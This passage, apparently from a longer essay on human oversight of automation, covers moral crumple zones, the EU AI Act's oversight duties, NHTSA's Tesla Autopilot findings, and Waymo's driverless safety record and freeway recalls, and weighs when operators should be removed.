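When an organisation relies on operators to make up for a machine's weaknesses, it can also blame them for its failures. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone" (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). She argues that the operator nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame and protect the technology, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France 447, whose pilots had to take over without warning. The reprimand that an Army board recommended after a Patriot missile hit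 an F-18 also fits the pattern.

Bainbridge wrote that operators who cannot practise taking over have work that is "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to gain or keep the abilities that the responsibility requires. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. AI can also weaken people's sense that the work is theirs. In Bergh and Vassar's experiment, students who used ChatGPT credited themselves with only 45% of the code they handed in, although an employer would hold them responsible for all of it. The other group credited themselves with 81%.

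Misplaced blame can make the next accident more likely. Suppose a manufacturer could fix a fault for $10 million, and the fault would otherwise cause accidents costing $50 million. If courts and investigators assign nine-tenths of that cost to operators and their employers, the manufacturer expects to pay $5 million, so it saves money by leaving the fault alone.

Operators are sometimes at fault, and some would take less care if nobody ever held them responsible. Elish's cases show that blame can fall on the wrong person, but not how often it does. A fair investigator would ask whether the operator had enough information, time, practice and authority to prevent the harm. An operator with ten seconds and a misleading display probably could not have prevented it, unlike one who ignored a clear warning for ten minutes.

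### How the EU AI Act divides the duty

The European Union's AI Act places these duties on organisations as well as the person using the system. It distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems, from deployers, which use them in their work. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in some medical devices.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
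| 4 | Providers and deployers | Take measures towards AI literacy among their staff |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the machine to fit the people overseeing it. Its design has to let them understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. Article 26 mainly requires employers to fit the operator to the machine, but it also requires them to give overseers "authority" and "support", which means the power to say no and the means to do the job. An employer who trains an overseer but punishes her for delays would not meet that requirement.

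Neither article applies yet. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* says the law postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for uses such as hiring, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products.

Article 4 has applied since February 2025, but lawmakers have since weakened it. It originally required organisations to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent," that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Tech Jack Solutions reported in May 2026 that negotiators had replaced "ensure" with "take measures to support". An employer could probably meet that requirement by offering a course, even if staff learned little from it. The change matters less than the delay to the other two articles, since general courses have done little to protect people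 from a machine's mistakes.

Even when all three articles apply, a provider might try to pass the burden on. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, which could require the overseer to check every output. If the system produces 500 outputs a day and each takes five minutes to check, she would need almost 42 hours to check one day's outputs. A regulator could reply that nobody can effectively oversee such a system, so the provider has broken Article 14. But it does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must be able to catch, so regulators and courts will have to decide what "effectively" means.

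## Whether to keep the operator at all: driver assistance and driverless cars

If nobody can supervise a machine effectively, its owner can give the whole task to either the machine or a person. Driving is a good test of this idea, because millions of people already supervise cars that steer themselves, usually without any training. A driving licence does not show that someone can watch a car steer itself for an hour and notice the one moment when it steers the wrong way.

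### The case against sharing the task

People who would remove the operator start from the problem that operators can become less attentive as machines improve. Suppose a self-steering system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, and its driver, who knows it is unreliable, catches 99% of these mistakes. The car will crash about once in 100,000 miles. The manufacturer then makes the mistakes ten times rarer, but the driver now sees so few that her attention drifts. She catches only 90% of them, so the car still crashes about once in 100,000 miles.

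That alone does not justify removing her, since without her the improved car would crash once in 10,000 miles. Removing the driver reduces crashes only if she causes more than she prevents. A very reliable system might make 100 dangerous mistakes in 100 million miles. If a drowsy driver corrects 50 of them but causes 60 crashes of her own, perhaps by grabbing the wheel in alarm, the car would be safer without her.

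The driver's presence also lets manufacturers sell less reliable systems. A company can market a system that fails every 1,000 miles if the driver is responsible for catching the failures, and it can blame her when she doesn't. It could not run an empty car that failed so often. Without a driver, the developer has to make the machine handle the hard cases or keep it away from them. Hawley's doubts about whether anyone can reliably supervise a complex system support removing the driver, as does Amin and colleagues' model, in which a good enough machine does best alone.

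The same reasoning can also favour giving the task back to the person. With automatic emergency braking, the person drives and the machine watches for a collision. Machines don't get bored, so this arrangement gives neither partner a job it does badly.

### Levels of automation

The standards body SAE International grades automated driving by how much it demands of the person.

| Level | What the automation does | What the person must do |
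|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Stay alert and be ready to take over at all times |
| 3 | Drives by itself in certain conditions | Sit in the driver's seat and take over when asked |
| 4 | Drives by itself in certain conditions | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives by itself in all conditions | Nothing |

Tesla's Autopilot, General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems that anyone can buy. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4. Level 3 cars are very rare, and nobody has built a Level 5 car. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) notes that Level 2 systems carry their own risks, because supervising them is monotonous and many drivers trust them too much.

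The human's role in a Level 2 car is quite different from that in a Level 4 car, even though Level 2 looks like a small step towards Level 4. A Level 2 driver is responsible for every mistake the car makes, including those that trigger no warning, whereas a Level 4 passenger can go to sleep.

### What investigators found about Autopilot

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated Autopilot after a Tesla Model S hit a lorry crossing its path in May 2016. NHTSA closed the case without identifying a defect trend. It noted that Tesla had added a "strike out" rule, under which drivers who ignored alerts could lose Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

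Crashes into stationary emergency vehicles later prompted a larger investigation. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. Investigators set aside 377, mostly because another vehicle was at fault or the evidence was inconclusive. They sorted the other 579 by what happened.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
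| The Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 |
| The Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| The driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident | 111 |
| The car was running a test version of Full Self-Driving, a more ambitious Tesla system | 75 |
| Other | 37 |

The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people. In 109 of them, investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels more than 150 metres in five seconds. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks.

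This is strong evidence that many of the drivers were not supervising the car. It does not show that Autopilot made driving more dangerous, because the investigators studied crashes and could not count the mistakes that drivers caught. People who drive without assistance look away from the road too. NHTSA could not establish Autopilot's crash rate. Tesla mostly learns of a crash when an airbag or a similar device fires. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record in the US, so a crash rate based on those devices alone would leave out most crashes.

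Some of the trouble came from ordinary design faults that a manufacturer could correct without removing the driver. If an Autopilot driver turned the wheel, she met resistance, and enough force switched off the automatic steering while the cruise control kept the car moving. A driver who didn't realise that the automatic steering was off could then drift out of her lane. Of the 55 crashes of this kind that investigators examined in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. Rival systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed by themselves. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control.

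### The recall and its aftermath

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, covering every model it had built with Autopilot. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis but recalled the cars to settle the investigation. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it concluded that there had been a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse seemed to have played a part.

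Tesla supplied the remedy as an over-the-air software update, and 98.6% of the cars had received it by July 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025). Software has given designers a much faster way to reach every user; aircraft makers took about twenty years to replace the three-pointer altimeter.

It is less clear whether the update worked. In 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether it was adequate. Deaths have also continued. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, reports that Tesla's filing shows driver assistance was on when a 2024 Model Y left a motorway in Missouri. One crash cannot show whether drivers have become more attentive since the recall. That would require comparing crashes per mile before and after the recall, and Tesla's crash data are too incomplete for this.

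### Watching the driver or teaching her

Car makers can keep the driver and improve her supervision of the system in two obvious ways, by monitoring her more strictly or by teaching her what the system gets wrong.

Monitoring systems typically check for hands on the wheel or use a camera to see where the driver is looking. Both measure attention only indirectly, since a driver can rest her hands on the wheel while reading a message, or look at the road while thinking about something else. The Autopilot investigation shows that passing such a check is not enough to ensure that a driver is attentive. It also gives some reason to think that stricter checks would help, because NHTSA found Tesla unusual among manufacturers in combining weak monitoring with a system that drivers could use so freely. But the agency based this comparison on the systems' design and the circumstances of crashes, so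 the comparison doesn't show how many crashes better monitoring would prevent.

Education seems better suited to correcting false expectations than to keeping people alert. A driver who thinks that Autopilot will always stop for a parked fire engine needs to learn that it may not, but that lesson would probably do little for a driver who already knows this and has stopped watching the road. The Berlin experiments suggest that drivers would learn more from seeing the system fail than from reading a warning, and an instructor could safely stage a failure on a test track or in a simulator. A four-hour session for one driver of each of the two million recalled Teslas would take eight million hours.

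### Waymo's record without a driver

Waymo offers the best evidence of what can happen when a company removes the driver. Its own published analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas through June 2026. It estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
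|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo has a stake in these results, and some of its choices affect them. For example, it raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. The adjustment is reasonable, but without it the reduction would be about three-quarters instead of 82%. Waymo publishes the underlying data so other researchers can check its calculations.

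*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, reached a similar result by another method. Companies had to report even trivial bumps, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 incidents involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes met this standard. Waymo's crash rate was therefore 68% below that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The reduction varied from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was about the same as that of human drivers.

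The injury figures slightly overstate Waymo's safety, because nearly half of the cars in those 64 crashes had nobody inside to injure. The absence of deaths is also weak evidence of safety. Human drivers in these areas had a fatal crash about once in 45 million miles, so a fleet that was no safer would have had a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without one.

Even so, the two analyses make it very likely that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver on city streets. Teoh and colleagues point out that this average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car can beat it without being as safe as a careful driver.

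Neither analysis compares driverless cars with supervised ones. Waymo's advantage may come from its sensors and software, and an alert supervisor might reduce its crashes further. The ideal test would compare the same cars on the same streets with and without a supervisor. Waymo's supervised cars accounted for 25 of the 89 Waymo crashes that the researchers thought worth reporting to the police. But Waymo does not publish how far those cars drove, so nobody outside the company can calculate their crash rate.

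### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began offering passengers freeway rides in California in November 2025. In May 2026 its cars drove into active construction zones, and the company stopped the service. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled the cars in June after at least 13 such incidents. The company began gradually resuming freeway rides in late July.

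The problem returned in the autumn. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to get around police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until the company shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. The company has recalled all 4,488 of its cars but has no final remedy yet.

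None of the autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not have changed Waymo's injury figures. But a car that drives into a work crew at speed could kill several people. Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways, so even a perfect record on city streets would be weak evidence about this hazard.

An attentive driver would probably have avoided the closed lanes easily. Waymo seems to accept that a person is useful here, since it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

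### The people who remain

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says Waymo's cars are not autonomous, because remote staff can help when the cars run into trouble (quoted in Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). On this view, Waymo's operators are still part of the team, though they are no longer in the car.

The move still changes their job. If a car stops and requests help, a remote worker can study the scene and answer without having watched an uneventful road for an hour. This avoids the worst part of supervision, but only when the car detects a problem. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one won't request help. Waymo's remote staff may therefore be least useful when the machine is wrong and raises no alarm, which is the same situation that defeated Patriot's crews.

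Removing the driver also shifts work onto people outside the car. A police officer who waves a human driver to a stop usually expects her to stay there. Waymo's other recall that day concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for an officer's hand signals. According to Rivers, a software update had fixed this before the company filed the notice. Without the update, officers and road workers, who had not chosen to work with Waymo's cars, would have had to learn how to deal with them.

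Waymo's success also took a long time and depended on careful limits. The project started in 2009 and opened its public service in Phoenix in 2020. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes how Waymo enters new areas through trials on closed courses and then phased tests on public roads. When it enters a city, specialists ride in the cars first, then employees ride without a driver, and finally the public does. None of the cities in Waymo's safety analysis gets much snow.

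Another company's driverless cars may not be as safe as Waymo's. In October 2026 NHTSA (2026) began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, which number about 1,000, exceed speed limits in school zones. The agency has not yet decided whether to investigate. Waymo's figures cannot show whether the allegation is true, because they cover only Waymo's cars on the roads where those cars have driven.

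### When to remove the operator elsewhere

An organisation that wants to remove its operators should show that the machine alone causes less harm than the best practical team of operator and machine. Being safer than unaided people is not enough if a supervised machine would be safer still. Someone independent should check the comparison and count severe accidents separately.

It takes a great deal of evidence to rule out rare disasters. If human drivers have a fatal crash every 45 million miles, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. If airliners with pilots have a fatal accident once in 10 million flights, pilotless ones would need about 30 million flights without one. Patriot had 11 engagements in the 2003 invasion, so combat could never supply enough evidence. Its designers would have to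 rely on simulations, which may omit the cause of the next failure. Software changes add to the difficulty because, as Reimer observes, Waymo's current cars may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles.

The machine also needs to detect when it has left the conditions in which it works, and it needs something safe to do next. A driverless taxi can often pull over, but an airliner over the Atlantic cannot, and a missile battery that stops to wait for help may let an attack through. A program that reads scans is in a better position because it can pass unusual images to a radiologist, provided it can detect them.

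Finally, the organisation should be able to return the work to people. When California banned Waymo from its freeways, the cars could take slower roads, and passengers could find another driver. A hospital that had dismissed its radiologists could not suspend a faulty scan-reading system so easily. To be able to do so, it would have to keep enough radiologists reading scans regularly to take over the work, and include their salaries when calculating how much money the system saved.
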